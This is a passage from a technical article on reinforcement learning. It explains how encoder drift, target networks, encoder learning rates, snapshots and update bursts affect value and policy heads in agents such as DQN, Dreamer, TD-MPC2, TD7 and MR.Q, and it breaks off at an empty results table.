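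After a collapse, nearly all units in the last hidden layer are inactive and the policy gives the same, almost uniform action probabilities in every state. The delivery robot would choose at random at every fork, whatever its instructions. This could look like healthy exploration if only the average randomness of the actions is monitored, so a clearer sign is that the probabilities no longer vary between states. Healthy value estimates don't rule out a collapse. In the Atari game Phoenix, the value network's rank was still high when the policy collapsed. The policy networks had also lost much of their ability to fit new targets, so they did not recover with further training.

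Whether a shared encoder prevents collapse seems to depend on how frequent rewards are. When Moalla and colleagues let the policy and value heads share all earlier layers, the agents did better in two games with frequent rewards but collapsed in Gravitar, where rewards are rare. Sharing also became harmful in Phoenix when they hid each reward with 90% probability.

Drift and collapse may also be connected. When Moalla and colleagues penalized the distance between the current features and those of the policy that had collected the batch, the return no longer collapsed in the two Atari games they examined most closely. The penalty also kept the features from growing very large, so it is unclear whether limiting drift or limiting feature size mattered more. Their networks were fairly small and had no memory or normalization layers, so we can't infer from these results how often agents such as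 Dreamer or TD-MPC2 collapse in this way.

### Symptoms, causes and tests

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Return falls after encoder updates, and actions flip across large gaps | Heads lag behind the encoder | Pause the encoder and dynamics while the heads train on. Only this copy recovers |
| Many actions flip, but the return stays level | Churn between nearly equal actions | Add up the action gaps that the flips crossed. The total is small |
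| Predicted values far exceed returns, mainly for rare actions | Value extrapolation | Take those actions and compare the results with the predictions |
| Reward errors are high only on recent episodes | Changed data distribution | Restart from before the fall with a fixed policy collecting the data. The return stays high |
| Heads barely improve, even on fixed inputs | Plasticity loss | Train the network and a new one on the same arbitrary targets. The old one does much worse |
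| Value estimates swing or grow without limit | Unstable bootstrapping | Train a copy of the value head on recorded returns. It learns them well |
| Action probabilities are the same in every state | Collapsed features | Measure feature rank and count inactive units. Rank is very low and most units are inactive |
| An older saved agent now fails too | Changed task or environment | Compare recent rewards and transitions with older records of the same situations and actions |

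## Choosing the targets that the value head learns from

A value head learns partly from its own estimates, so each update can change the targets for the next one. Suppose the delivery robot's value head has a single weight w, and its encoder gives the fork a feature of 1 and the next spot in the corridor a feature of 2. There is no reward, so both true values are 0. With w = 1, the estimates are 1 for the fork and 2 for the corridor, and at γ = 0.9 the fork's target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Raising w to 1.8 matches that target but also raises the corridor's estimate to 3.6, so the fork's next target is 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24. If the batches contain only the step from the fork to the corridor, both estimates grow without limit.

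A target network is an older copy of the current network that supplies the value in the target while training changes the current network. With the copy held at w = 1, the fork's target stays at 1.8 and the current network's weight settles there. The next copy has a weight of 1.8, so the target rises to 3.24. The target network only delays the divergence in this example, but prevents it in other cases.

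Target networks became standard with the deep Q-network (DQN), a model-free agent that learned Atari games from images. According to *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022), DQN copies its entire network at intervals, whereas soft actor-critic (SAC), a later method for continuous control, keeps an exponential moving average of the weights. For a head on a changing encoder, both the age of the copy and how much of the network it includes matter.

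### How far the copy lags behind

An EMA with rate τ moves the target parameters θ̄ a small way towards the current parameters θ after every update:

θ̄ ← (1 − τ)θ̄ + τθ.

When the target network is an exponential moving average with update rate τ, parameters from j updates ago have a weight of τ(1 − τ)ʲ, and the weighted mean age is (1 − τ)/τ updates. The weight of an old version halves every ln 2 / (−ln(1 − τ)) updates. If the parameters are instead copied every N updates, their age rises from 0 to N − 1 and returns to 0 at the next copy, so the mean age is (N − 1)/2.

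| Rule | Mean age in updates | Half-life in updates | Weight on parameters at least 250 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMA, τ = 0.01 | 99 | 69 | 8% |
| EMA, τ = 0.005 | 199 | 138 | 29% |
| Copy every 100 updates | about 50 | None | 0% |
| Copy every 250 updates | about 125 | None | 0% |

If a parameter changes at a constant rate, an EMA lags behind it by exactly the mean age of the versions it averages. Copying every 199 updates gives the same average lag as τ = 0.01. Periodic copying keeps the head's target fixed between copies and then changes it all at once, whereas an EMA moves a little at every update and never completely discards an old version.

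DQN's target network is a copy that becomes increasingly out of date until it is next replaced. *Memory Merge DQN* (2026) proposes storing the last K versions of the network and merging them into the next target network, weighting them by how sensitive the Q-values are to the parameters. Its main hypothesis is that this memory helps as long as the old parameters remain compatible with the current value function; encoder drift can make them incompatible.

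A longer delay also slows the spread of correct values. In the short corridor, the robot receives its reward of 10 on the third step. Suppose all estimates start at 0, each target spans one step, and the agent copies its network every 250 updates. Before the first copy, only the value of the last step can become correct. The value one step earlier, 9, can be learned only after the first copy, and the fork's value, 8.1, only after the second, so learning the fork's value takes more than 500 updates. In the long corridor, it takes four copies, or more than 1,000 updates. Targets that span several steps, such as those in Dreamer and MuZero, shorten this wait.

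If the target copy is never updated, the value head can't learn beyond one round of targets. For example, if the copy values the corridor at 4 instead of 9, the fork's estimate stays at 3.6. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) proves that with a linear head and a completely frozen target, the current and target weights cannot jointly converge exponentially. Setting τ = 1 copies the updated weights immediately, which removes the lag.

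### An old head needs its old encoder

Copying the entire network keeps the old head with its old encoder, so the copy always computes the same value for a stored observation. That value may be out of date because the policy has improved or the current head has learned more, but the copied head still receives the features it was fitted to.

An agent that copies only the head loses this guarantee. Let φ and h be the current encoder and head, φ̄ and h̄ the older ones, and V the correct value. For the next observation x′, the error in the bootstrapped value is

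h̄(φ(x′)) − V(x′) = [h̄(φ(x′)) − h̄(φ̄(x′))] + [h̄(φ̄(x′)) − V(x′)].

The first bracket, which the head-swap test measures, is the extra error from running the old head on the new encoder. The second is the old head's error on the old encoder. The two can partly cancel, but the method doesn't ensure this.

In the earlier rotation example, suppose that nearness to the goal is the correct value and that h̄ is a value head. After the encoder has turned by 30 degrees, the old head outputs 0.49 for state B instead of the 0.10 it would output with the old encoder. At a discount of 0.99, this raises the target for the state before B by about 0.38.

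Errors of this kind accumulate if they have the same sign in successive states. With a discount factor of 0.99, if misreading adds 0.01 to the next value in every target, the estimates settle 0.99 × 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 0.99 too high. In practice the errors will often have different signs, as they do for states A and B in the rotation example.

The averaged encoder and averaged head never trained together, so averaging both parts differs slightly from keeping an old pair. Suppose a linear encoder turns by 0.1 degrees per update, the current head always matches it, and the agent averages both at τ = 0.01. The averaged pair outputs 0.87 for A and 0.097 for B, both about 3% too low. The averaged head on the current encoder outputs 0.91 for A and 0.23 for B. Averaging the encoder too removes nearly all of B's error in this example, though a deep encoder may not average so well.

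In a recurrent agent, the pair has to include the memory. *Memory-based control with recurrent neural networks* (2015) describes an early agent that kept slowly updated copies of both its recurrent value network and its recurrent policy. To compute a target, these copies process the stored history without using the current network's memory. The policy copy then chooses an action, and the value copy evaluates it.

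An old encoder and its matching value head are harder to use in a model-based agent, because the encoder can't encode an imagined state that has no image. To evaluate imagined states with the old pair, the agent would also have to keep the old dynamics model, start it from the recorded observation, and repeat the same actions. The old model might then predict a different outcome, so the resulting value could belong to a different situation. On replayed sequences the next observation is available, so the agent needs an extra copy of the encoder and another pass through it. The model-free agent TD7 keeps matched snapshots of this kind.

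### What the agents use for their targets

DreamerV2, the version of Dreamer before the 2025 one, is an example of the periodic approach. A third-party configuration for it, *dreamer v2*, replaces the slow target in full every 100 updates. The copy is about 50 updates old on average, but it evaluates imagined states from the current world model.

In the 2025 version, Hafner and colleagues compute returns with the current critic, so the value in the target comes from a critic updated as recently as the world model. To stabilize learning, they add a loss that pulls the critic's predictions towards those of a copy whose parameters are an exponential moving average (EMA) of the critic's.

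*Bridging the Gap Between Target Networks and Functional Regularization* (2022) shows how closely such a pull resembles an ordinary target network. For a Q-function, with a bar marking the older copy, one can rewrite the usual error as

r + γQ̄(s′) − Q(s) = [r + γ(Q(s) + Q̄(s′) − Q̄(s)) − Q(s)] + γ[Q̄(s) − Q(s)].

Expanding the right-hand side cancels the added terms. The first part resembles a bootstrapped error in which the old network supplies only the difference between successive values. The second part pulls the current estimate for s towards the old one, with a fixed weight of γ. With a separate regularizer, such as Dreamer's, the designer can choose that weight and use the current critic for the return.

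But the regularizer can still pull the critic towards an outdated value, because the averaged critic applies older weights to the current model state. Suppose the loss gives equal weight to the return and the averaged critic's output. If the return for state B is 0.10 and the averaged critic outputs 0.49, the prediction that minimizes the loss is about 0.29. Once the encoder stops turning, the average catches up with the critic and this error disappears. If the encoder keeps turning by 0.1 degrees per update and the average has a rate of 0.01, a linear critic lags behind the encoder by about 9 degrees and outputs 0.22 for B, even if every return is correct. Computing returns with the current critic therefore reduces the mismatch without removing it. These rates and weights are illustrative and not Dreamer's settings.

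TD-MPC2 computes its target with older, averaged copies of its five value heads. In the equations of Hansen and colleagues, only these heads have averaged copies, so the target has the same mismatch as in the 30-degree example. Taking the lower of two estimates reduces overestimation when the heads make different errors, but it may not help against drift, because all five heads receive the same displaced latent state and can be wrong in the same direction.

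A TD-MPC2 implementation may differ from the equations, so it is worth checking which encoder produces the latent state in the value target. One way is to hold the averaged heads, the policy and the dynamics fixed, add small noise to the current encoder's parameters, and recompute the targets from the same batch. If the targets change, the averaged heads depend on the current encoder.

The head-swap test can measure how much the mismatch shifts the targets. The typical shift is γ times the average difference between the value heads' outputs on the recorded next observations. If that difference is 0.02 after 100 updates and grows steadily, an EMA with τ = 0.01 will add an error of roughly 0.02 to each bootstrapped value, and one with τ = 0.005 will add roughly 0.04. A larger τ is then worth testing, provided the value estimates remain stable.

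MuZero has no averaged copy of its value head. In its Atari training, it bootstraps from the value produced by a search, which uses an encoder and heads from the same point in training. The stored search value can become outdated, but later changes to the encoder can't alter it. The MuZero Reanalyze variant instead bootstraps from a target network with recent parameters.

| Agent | Source of the bootstrapped value | Encoder or model that supplies the latent state |
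|---|---|---|
| DQN | Periodic copy of the whole network | Copied with the head |
| DreamerV2 configuration | Periodic copy of the critic | Current |
| Dreamer, 2025 version | Current critic, with a pull towards an averaged critic | Current |
| TD-MPC2 | Lower of two averaged value functions | Current |
| MuZero on Atari | Search | The network that ran the search |

### Experiments with copying only the last layer

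The consistent-pair argument implies a drawback but not how large it is. The most direct evidence comes from *Bridging the performance-gap between target-free and target-based reinforcement learning* (Vincent, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025), which compares a full copy of the network, a copy of only the last linear layer, and no copy. When only the last layer is copied, an old linear head computes the target from the current network's features. The agents are model-free, so no world-model loss shapes those features.

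Performance was measured as the area under the learning curve, which reflects both learning speed and final score, relative to the version with a full target network. On 15 Atari games with a plain convolutional network and no normalization, removing the target network lowered this area by 60%. Copying only the last layer, so that an old head was applied to changing features, lowered it by 18%.

That 18% does not isolate the effect of the mismatch, because sharing the features also lets the targets move at every update, which a full copy prevents. Vincent and colleagues measured this movement as target churn, the absolute change in a target caused by one batch update. With a full copy, churn is zero until the copy is replaced. The shared-feature agents accumulated some churn, but less than the agents without a target network. The shared-feature agents' gradients were also more similar to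 those that a full target network would have produced, especially early in training.

Using an old head on newer features may do little harm. By default, the agents replaced their old last layer every 8,000 steps, so it was 4,000 steps old on average. Vincent and colleagues tried five replacement intervals in the game Tutankham, and the shared-feature agents performed about equally well with all of them. If the old head's errors on changed features had been a serious problem there, longer intervals should have hurt performance more. But this was only one game, and the features may have changed mainly in directions that didn't affect the last layer's output.

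Vincent and colleagues then added more heads. The frozen head supplies the target for a second head, whose output supplies the target for a third, and so on. All the heads use the same current features, and whenever the frozen head is replaced, each head copies the parameters of the next one in the chain. This trains several rounds of bootstrapping at once, which partly offsets the slow spread of values described above.

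With layer normalization, which rescales the activations within each layer, removing the target network lowered performance by only 10% on the same 15 games. A chain of ten heads did 6% better than the full target network while using about half as many parameters. But fifty heads did slightly worse than ten, perhaps because the shared features could not support so many different value functions. The advantage of ten heads doesn't show that old heads estimate values correctly from new features, because the longer chain speeds up learning for another reason.

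The results held in some other settings, but not all. When agents learned from a fixed set of Atari recordings, ten heads reduced the performance loss from 26% to 6%. On seven difficult simulated control tasks, Vincent and colleagues used a variant of SAC that is more similar to TD-MPC2 because it has an EMA and a critic that predicts a distribution of returns. Averaging only the last layer recovered the performance lost by removing the target network. But when agents learned from each new step without a replay buffer, one old head brought no clear improvement.

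These experiments make TD-MPC2's design more plausible, since they show that an averaged head can be useful without an averaged encoder. They don't establish that the mismatch between the two is harmless in TD-MPC2. Its reward and consistency losses also update the encoder and can change features in ways that the value loss alone would not. Its value functions also have several layers, so the copied part is nonlinear.

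### Agents without a target network

Removing the target network avoids this mismatch because the current head always receives latent states from the current encoder, but every update can then move the targets, as in the fork example. Several methods use normalization to limit this movement.

Layer normalization limits the output of a linear head. If it rescales n features to mean 0 and variance 1, their vector has a length of at most √n, so a linear head with weights w can't output more than ‖w‖√n. In the fork example, the corridor's latent state was twice as large as the fork's, which amplified a small error. With several features per state, normalization would give both vectors the same length and remove that source of amplification. It would also remove the difference in scale, so the encoder would have to represent any useful distinction between the two places in some other way.

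Two well-known methods of this kind are PQN and CrossQ. PQN uses layer normalization and gathers data from many parallel environments, which makes each batch more varied. CrossQ, a method for continuous control, uses batch normalization. Vincent and colleagues explain that this addresses differences in the distribution of the value network's inputs. Current and next state-action pairs can be distributed differently because the current actions come from the replay buffer, while the next actions come from the current policy.

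A target network can still help when an agent uses normalization. Vincent and colleagues cite later work in which adding one improved CrossQ. They also found that batch normalization lowered performance on Atari and, on the control tasks, hurt the version with a full target network. On the control tasks, they therefore compared agents that use batch normalization but no target network with an agent that uses a target network but no batch normalization. Because these agents differ in both respects, the comparison shows which complete design worked better but does not isolate the effect of the target network.

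Removing the averaged heads from Dreamer or TD-MPC2 is easy to try but risky to adopt without a test. The loss was 60% in the plain Atari network and 10% with layer normalization, so the damage depends heavily on the architecture. TD-MPC2 uses layer normalization throughout, so its loss may be closer to 10%, though no experiment here measured it.

### What the convergence proofs assume

The fork example combines three features that can make value learning diverge: bootstrapping, an approximate value function, and data that do not follow the policy under evaluation. Researchers call this combination the deadly triad. There are proofs that a target network can prevent the divergence under certain conditions, and those conditions help determine whether the proofs apply to an agent with a changing encoder.

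Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, prove convergence for linear value functions. Each state-action pair has a fixed feature vector x, and the agent learns only the weights w. The target weights θ follow more slowly:

w ← w + α(δx − ηw),

θ ← Γ₁(θ + β(Γ₂(w) − θ)).

Here δ is the bootstrapped error computed with θ, and α and β are step sizes. The ridge regularization term ηw penalizes large weights. The projections Γ₁ and Γ₂ shorten any vector that exceeds a set length. The step sizes must shrink over time, with β becoming much smaller than α, and the features must not be too large. For policy evaluation, the proof also requires linearly independent features and a data-collecting policy that keeps visiting every state-action pair.

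In the fork example, with the target weight held at θ, the update settles at w = 1.8θ/(1 + η). Without a penalty (η = 0), each round multiplies the weight by 1.8. With η = 1, the factor is 0.9 and the weight shrinks towards its correct value of 0. But the penalty also introduces bias, since the same η would halve the head's prediction if the fork had a fixed non-zero target. Zhang and colleagues therefore prove convergence to a regularized solution, not to the exact values.

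*Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (2022) confirms that a target network alone does not always prevent Q-learning from diverging. Ordinary Q-learning diverges in Baird's counterexample, and a target network prevents this because the features there can represent every value function. But the paper gives another example, with more limited features, in which Q-learning diverges even with a target network. Its remedy is to truncate the value estimates in addition to using a target network.

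Deep networks need a different analysis. *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) provides one for periodic copying, treating k updates followed by a copy as one large step of the target parameters. This step behaves like ordinary bootstrapped learning when k is small and approaches a complete fit to fixed targets when k is very large. Copying can therefore help when the complete fit is stable but ordinary learning is not. In the fork example, a complete fit multiplies the weight by 1.8, so lengthening the interval between copies cannot make learning stable.

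For a fixed step size α, they prove convergence if

k > 1 + [ln(1 − F) − ln(T + F)] / ln(1 − αλ).

F is the largest factor by which a complete fit can multiply an error, and it must be below 1. T is the same factor for one ordinary update, and λ is the smallest curvature of the loss. With F = 0.85, T = 1.5 and α = 0.1, at least 28 updates per copy are needed when the curvature is 1 and at least 275 when it is 0.1, so an interval that suits one network can be far too short for another.

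Fellows and colleagues tested this on Baird's counterexample with a step size of 0.01 and a discount of 0.99. The parameters diverged with k = 1, which amounts to having no target network, and diverged more slowly with k = 5 and k = 10. They converged with k of 500 or more. In their analysis, periodic copying no longer improves convergence as the step size shrinks towards zero. Target networks help in practice because agents keep using step sizes that are not close to zero.

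The theorem applies only to the value of one fixed policy, and it assumes independent samples, limited noise, and a loss that curves upwards in every direction in the region that the parameters visit. Fellows and colleagues prove that suitable regularization can make the complete fit stable without changing the solutions, but the regularization needs tuning for each problem. The parameters converge only to within some distance of a solution, because noise keeps moving them.

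When the encoder changes, the important assumption is which parameters the agent copies. Zhang and colleagues hold the features fixed. Fellows and colleagues let them change, but copy all the value function's parameters and train them on one value loss. A full copy of the encoder and head fits these assumptions, but an averaged head on an encoder that also learns from images, rewards or latent predictions does not. Neither proof therefore establishes whether value learning in Dreamer or TD-MPC2 will converge.

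### Errors that a target network leaves in place

A target network slows changes in the bootstrapped value, but it can't correct errors in the reward added to that value. If the reward head outputs 0.05 instead of 0 in one corner of the building, the estimated value of staying there rises towards 16.7 at γ = 0.997, whatever the copying interval or averaging rate. With one-step targets and a copy every 250 updates, the estimate needs 231 copies, or about 58,000 updates, to get halfway. This gives an observer more time to notice the error, but recovery is just as slow. If retraining fixes the reward head, the target network still holds the inflated value, and the estimate needs another 231 copies to lose half of it.

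A target network also cannot restore what a latent feature used to mean. In the example with the charger beside the goal, battery charge equals nearness in every logged state. After the encoder rotates by 90 degrees, a mismatched old value head reads battery charge, while a matched old pair still reads nearness. Both produce the same targets on the logged states as before the rotation. They would give different values for a fully charged robot far from the goal, but this difference cannot affect the value loss as long as no such state enters the batches.

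## Deciding when the encoder may change

A target network slows changes in the value head's targets, but the latent states that all the heads read can still change at every update. Designers can limit these changes by lowering the encoder's learning rate, passing its changes on to the heads only at intervals, penalizing changes that disturb the heads' outputs, or stopping the encoder's training. Stricter limits give the heads steadier inputs but make it harder for the encoder to learn new features.

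### A slower encoder

The mildest way to limit changes to the encoder is to train it at a lower learning rate than the networks that use its output. *JEDI* (Lim, Shah and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model that predicts the next latent state by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing it in steps. It sets the encoder's learning rate to 0.3 times that of the denoiser, the network that removes the noise.

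Slowing the encoder could reduce a trailing head's lag. If the head's best weights move only 0.3 times as far per update, the drift term in the tracking bound of Cutler and colleagues falls to 9% of its previous value. In the rotation example, slowing the encoder from 0.1 to 0.03 degrees per update cuts the head's lag from about 10 degrees to about 3. Its output for state B falls from 0.23 to 0.14, closer to the correct 0.10. However, the encoder then needs more than three times as many updates to travel the same distance, even when it has something useful to learn.

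Lim and colleagues chose the ratio for a different reason, to keep the latent states from collapsing, and they describe the choice as in the spirit of TD-MPC2. Their main ablations, on five Atari games, vary other parts of the design, so JEDI's good scores are not evidence that a ratio of 0.3 keeps heads valid.

The case for a lower rate is stronger when the encoder is recurrent. Luo, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Recurrent Off-Policy RL Requires a Context-Encoder-Specific Learning Rate*, found that even a small change in a recurrent network's parameters can greatly alter its output late in a sequence, because each step passes the altered memory on to the next. According to their analysis, the change grows with the length of the sequence and then levels off. A simplified calculation shows why. If each step adds a displacement ε and carries over a fraction ρ of the existing one,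 the total after T steps is

ε(1 − ρᵀ)/(1 − ρ).

With ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.95, the displacement is 0.01 after one step, 0.08 after ten and 0.20 after a hundred. A parameter change that would be harmless in an encoder without memory can therefore have up to 20 times the effect in a recurrent one.

Luo and colleagues point out that such changes can make the value head's bootstrapped targets fluctuate. Their method, RESeL, lowers the learning rate of the recurrent encoder only. The other layers keep the higher rate because nothing amplifies their changes from step to step. The separate rate made training significantly more stable in tests on 18 tasks with incomplete observations and five with complete ones. Training on short pieces of each episode would also limit the amplification, but the network would then face longer sequences in use than in training. RESeL has no world model, but the same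 amplification can occur in Dreamer, whose latent state also depends on a recurrent memory.

The best ratio of the encoder's learning rate to the head's seems to vary widely. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) tried five learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.0001, for a critic's recurrent encoder on a bandit task, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. It chose 0.000003, about a thirtieth of the critic head's rate, and reports that a small rate was crucial for stable training. JEDI's ratio is about ten times higher. Anyone tuning this setting can run the head-swap test over a fixed number of updates at each candidate rate and check that the agent still learns new situations at a reasonable speed.

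### The two-timescale argument

Proofs about value learning often use a two-timescale argument, which treats the slower of two learning processes as fixed when analyzing the faster one. *Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning* (2019) describes this argument. Let αₜ be the head's step size at update t and βₜ the encoder's. The usual condition is that βₜ/αₜ approaches 0. The head then has time to get close to its best weights for the current features before those features move much, so the encoder always works with a nearly fitted head.

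For example, let the head's step size αₜ be t⁻⁰·⁶ and the encoder's step size βₜ be t⁻⁰·⁹. The encoder's step is then 13% of the head's after 1,000 updates and 1.6% after a million. In the rotation example, the lag would shrink in roughly the same proportion.

Chung and colleagues used this argument in 2019 for a method that learns nonlinear features for a linear value function. *Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning* lists their algorithm among those proven to converge. It also notes that target networks fit the same pattern, with the target copy as the slow process.

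The proof does not apply to an agent such as JEDI, because a constant ratio of 0.3 never approaches 0 and a head with several layers may not reach its best weights even on fixed features. Meeting the condition would also be a drawback in a changing environment, because an encoder whose steps shrink towards zero eventually almost stops learning. That would suit a delivery robot that works in one finished building better than one that keeps entering new buildings.

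### Snapshots in TD7

An encoder can also learn at full speed while the heads read a frozen copy of it. Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *For SALE*, built this into TD7, a model-free agent for continuous control. TD7 receives a short list of physical measurements instead of images. One encoder, f, turns the state s into an embedding, and another, g, combines that embedding with an action a. Both learn from a single loss,

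(g(f(s), a) − sg(f(s′)))²,

which trains the combined embedding to predict the embedding of the next state s′. The value and policy losses do not reach either encoder.

TD7 keeps three versions of the encoders. The newest one trains at every step. The current value and policy heads read a snapshot, zₜ, and the target heads read the snapshot before that, zₜ₋₁. The value update is

Qₜ₊₁(zₜ(s, a), s, a) ≈ r + γQₜ(zₜ₋₁(s′, a′), s′, a′),

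where zₜ(s, a) stands for the embeddings of both the state and the state-action pair. The target policy chooses a′, also using the older snapshot. Every n steps, all the copies advance together. The current heads become the target heads, the current snapshot becomes the older one, and the newest encoders supply a fresh snapshot. The table shows the ages that result if n is 250.

| Part | Encoder version it reads | Age of that version in updates |
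|---|---|---|
| Current value and policy heads | Latest snapshot | 0 to 249 |
| Target value and policy heads | Previous snapshot | 250 to 499 |

TD7's target heads always take their input from the encoder version they were trained on, unlike TD-MPC2's averaged value heads. TD7's current heads are less protected, because they keep their weights when the encoder copies advance, and their input then changes all at once by 250 updates' worth of drift.

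Under this schedule, each advance in the rotation example turns the features by 25 degrees, and the head then has 250 updates to adjust.

| Schedule | Lag of the head | Output for state B (correct: 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder changes at every update | About 10° throughout | 0.23 |
| Encoder changes at 0.3 of that speed | About 3° throughout | 0.14 |
| Snapshot every 250 updates | From 27° down to 2° | From 0.45 down to 0.13 |

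Averaged over the 250 updates, the head's output for B is 0.23 with both snapshots and continuous change, so the average error is the same. With snapshots, the error is largest just after each advance and smallest at the end of the interval, when the agent makes its target copy. The value in the next targets is therefore 0.13 instead of 0.23.

Longer intervals are riskier. With a snapshot every 1,000 updates, the features would turn by 100 degrees at once, and the head would rank B above A for about the next 65 updates. An agent that uses its current heads during those updates may act badly. It could instead use the last matched encoder and heads, but its policy would then be older.

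TD7 has a separate mechanism that could be used to decide when the encoder may change. It keeps each policy fixed for several episodes, records how well the policy performs, and uses the best one at test time. A saved policy is useful only with the encoder version it was trained on.

### How much TD7's experiments support freezing

Fujimoto and colleagues justify the snapshots by noting that inconsistent inputs can make training unstable. They also compared many variants of TD7 on five simulated robots, with ten runs per task and a million steps per run. One variant, which trained the encoders on the value loss as well as the prediction loss, performed significantly worse than the decoupled design.

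Another variant gave the heads the newest embeddings instead of frozen ones. Fujimoto and colleagues use this group of variants to draw conclusions about which inputs the heads need, not about how often those inputs should change. The study is therefore stronger evidence for not training the encoder on the value loss than for freezing the embeddings. TD7's average gain of 50.7% over its predecessor TD3 after five million steps doesn't show whether freezing helps either, because TD7 makes several other changes to TD3.

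TD7 normally trains its encoders to predict the next state's embedding. Performance was much worse when the target also included the next action, which comes from the current policy, so the target changed whenever the policy did. Several targets that depended only on the next state performed similarly to one another. Keeping the policy out of the encoder's targets removes one source of drift without slowing the encoder.

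The comparison of inputs also revealed a weakness of decoupling. A value head did poorly when it received only the state-action embedding, and significantly better when it also received the original state and action. An embedding trained to predict the next state may omit information about the reward or the current policy. The original state and action make up for this, and they cannot drift. TD7 passes them through a linear layer trained with each head, so the heads can learn features that the embedding lacks. An agent that works from camera images would need a second image encoder to do the same, and that encoder would drift too.

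TD7 also controls the scale of its features by dividing the state embedding by the average absolute value of its entries, so (2, −4, 6) becomes (0.5, −1, 1.5). This prevents the encoder from increasing a head's outputs merely by making all its features larger, but the encoder can still rotate the embedding or swap features.

Frozen inputs did not make TD7's value estimates stable by themselves. On the Ant task, the return rose over training but had large dips, which coincided with jumps in the estimated value. Fujimoto and colleagues attribute the jumps to extrapolation on rare actions. Their remedy is to clip the bootstrapped value to the range of values already estimated for the recorded data:

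r + γ · clip(Q(s′, a′), Q_min, Q_max).

If recorded actions have values between 0 and 10 and the head gives an unfamiliar action a value of 40, the bootstrapped part of the target is 9.9 instead of 39.6 at γ = 0.99.

The success of clipping is weak evidence about the cause, because clipping would also limit a jump that came from a changed encoder. A better clue is that changing the size of the inputs that contain the action could steady or unsettle the value estimates, although the state embedding stayed the same. The size of the replay buffer also affected stability. Both findings fit extrapolation better than drift. In a similar agent, a dip in return therefore does not have to come from the encoder, even if the encoder is changing at the time.

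### Updating the encoder in bursts

TD7's successor, MR.Q, avoids the extra snapshots by pausing the encoder's training. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) divides training into intervals of a fixed number of steps. At the start of each interval, the agent copies its encoder, value head and policy head into target networks. It then updates the encoder many times in a row, one update for each step in the interval. For the rest of the interval, only the heads learn, while their inputs and the networks that produce the value targets stay fixed.

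The encoder gets the same number of updates as it would under continuous training, and only their timing changes. In the rotation example, a burst of 250 updates again turns the features by 25 degrees. As with TD7's snapshots, the head's errors are high after the burst and low before the next one.

MR.Q does not pass the original observation to its heads, so its encoder has to retain everything they need. To achieve this, its loss predicts the reward and the end of the episode as well as the next embedding, over several steps. The value and policy losses still don't reach the encoder. A theorem for the linear case explains why these predictions could suffice. Suppose a linear function of the features z predicts the reward with an error of at most e_r, and another predicts the next features with errors that add up to at most e_z. The error of the resulting value estimate is then at most

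(e_r + w_max · e_z)/(1 − γ),

where w_max is the largest weight in the value head. With e_r = 0.01, e_z = 0.005, w_max = 2 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 2. Features that predict rewards and transitions well can thus support a value head that never shaped them, although the factor 1/(1 − γ) magnifies small errors a hundredfold.

As implemented, MR.Q departs from the theorem's assumptions by predicting the next state's embedding without the next action, for the same reason as TD7, and by using a nonlinear value head. Fujimoto and colleagues tested it on 118 environments with one set of hyperparameters, and it was competitive with both specialized and general agents. These results show that an agent can learn well when its encoder changes only in bursts, but the schedule's contribution is unclear because MR.Q also differs from the other agents in its losses and architecture.

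*Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces DR.Q, the successor to MR.Q. Like MR.Q, it learns a representation from predictions and separately learns a value and policy on top of that representation. Lyu and colleagues argue that a small distance between predicted and actual embeddings does not guarantee useful features. An encoder that shrinks all its features by a factor of ten cuts the squared distance by a factor of 100 without adding any information to the prediction. DR.Q therefore adds a loss that increases the mutual information between the two embeddings (how much one reveals about the other).

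DR.Q also changes which experiences the agent trains on. It samples the experience that is i places behind the newest one with a probability proportional to

|δᵢ|^α · (1 − ε)ⁱ.

Here δᵢ is the error of the value estimate, α controls how much that error matters, and ε sets how fast old experiences fade. With ε = 0.0001, an experience 10,000 places back has 37% of the weight of a new one with the same error. Lyu and colleagues introduced this weighting because representations can overfit to early, poor experience. On 73 control tasks, DR.Q generally matched or outperformed strong agents, including MR.Q and TD-MPC2. But the fading is a risk for a head that must remain valid in old situations, because the encoder trains less on those situations and so fewer updates correct the effects of drift on them.

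A fixed interval may release a new encoder before the heads have adjusted to the last one. *Scrutinize What We Ignore* (2024) explores using the policy's measured performance to decide when the encoder may be updated. Its agent learns from recorded data and uses a context encoder to infer which of several related tasks it faces. Measuring performance requires running the policy in the environment, which an agent with only recorded data is usually meant to avoid, and the paper suggests looking for more efficient estimates. In a model-based agent, the trigger could instead be the reward head's error on held-out recorded rewards. This would not require running the policy, but it would not detect a policy head that has yet to adjust.

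Bursts should be easier than snapshots to add to an agent such as Dreamer, because they need no extra copy of the dynamics model. With bursts, the agent can train its world model for a while, then freeze it while the actor and critic train on imagined rollouts. TD7 and MR.Q do not use imagined rollouts to train their heads, so their results do not show how well this would work.

### Penalizing changes in a head's output

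Schedules treat all encoder changes alike, including those that would not affect any head's output. A penalty can be more selective. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) uses one in imitation learning, where a student policy copies a teacher. The teacher receives information that the student lacks, such as the location of obstacles behind the agent. To stop the teacher from relying on this information, RAIL maps both sets of observations into a shared latent space and trains one policy on it.

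Each round of training has two phases. The policy stays fixed while the encoders learn, and the encoders then stay fixed while the policy learns by PPO. Before the encoders start to change, RAIL saves a copy of them. It then runs the same policy on the old and new latent states of each observation and adds the loss

−mean[cos(u_old, u)],

where u_old and u are the policy's two output vectors and cos is the cosine similarity between them. This is a head-swap test in the form of a loss. It discourages the encoders from changing the policy's outputs but leaves them free to change features that the policy ignores.

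Mammadov and colleagues trained RAIL with and without this penalty on four tasks, with five runs each.

| Task | Measure | Teacher with penalty | Teacher without | Student with penalty | Student without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
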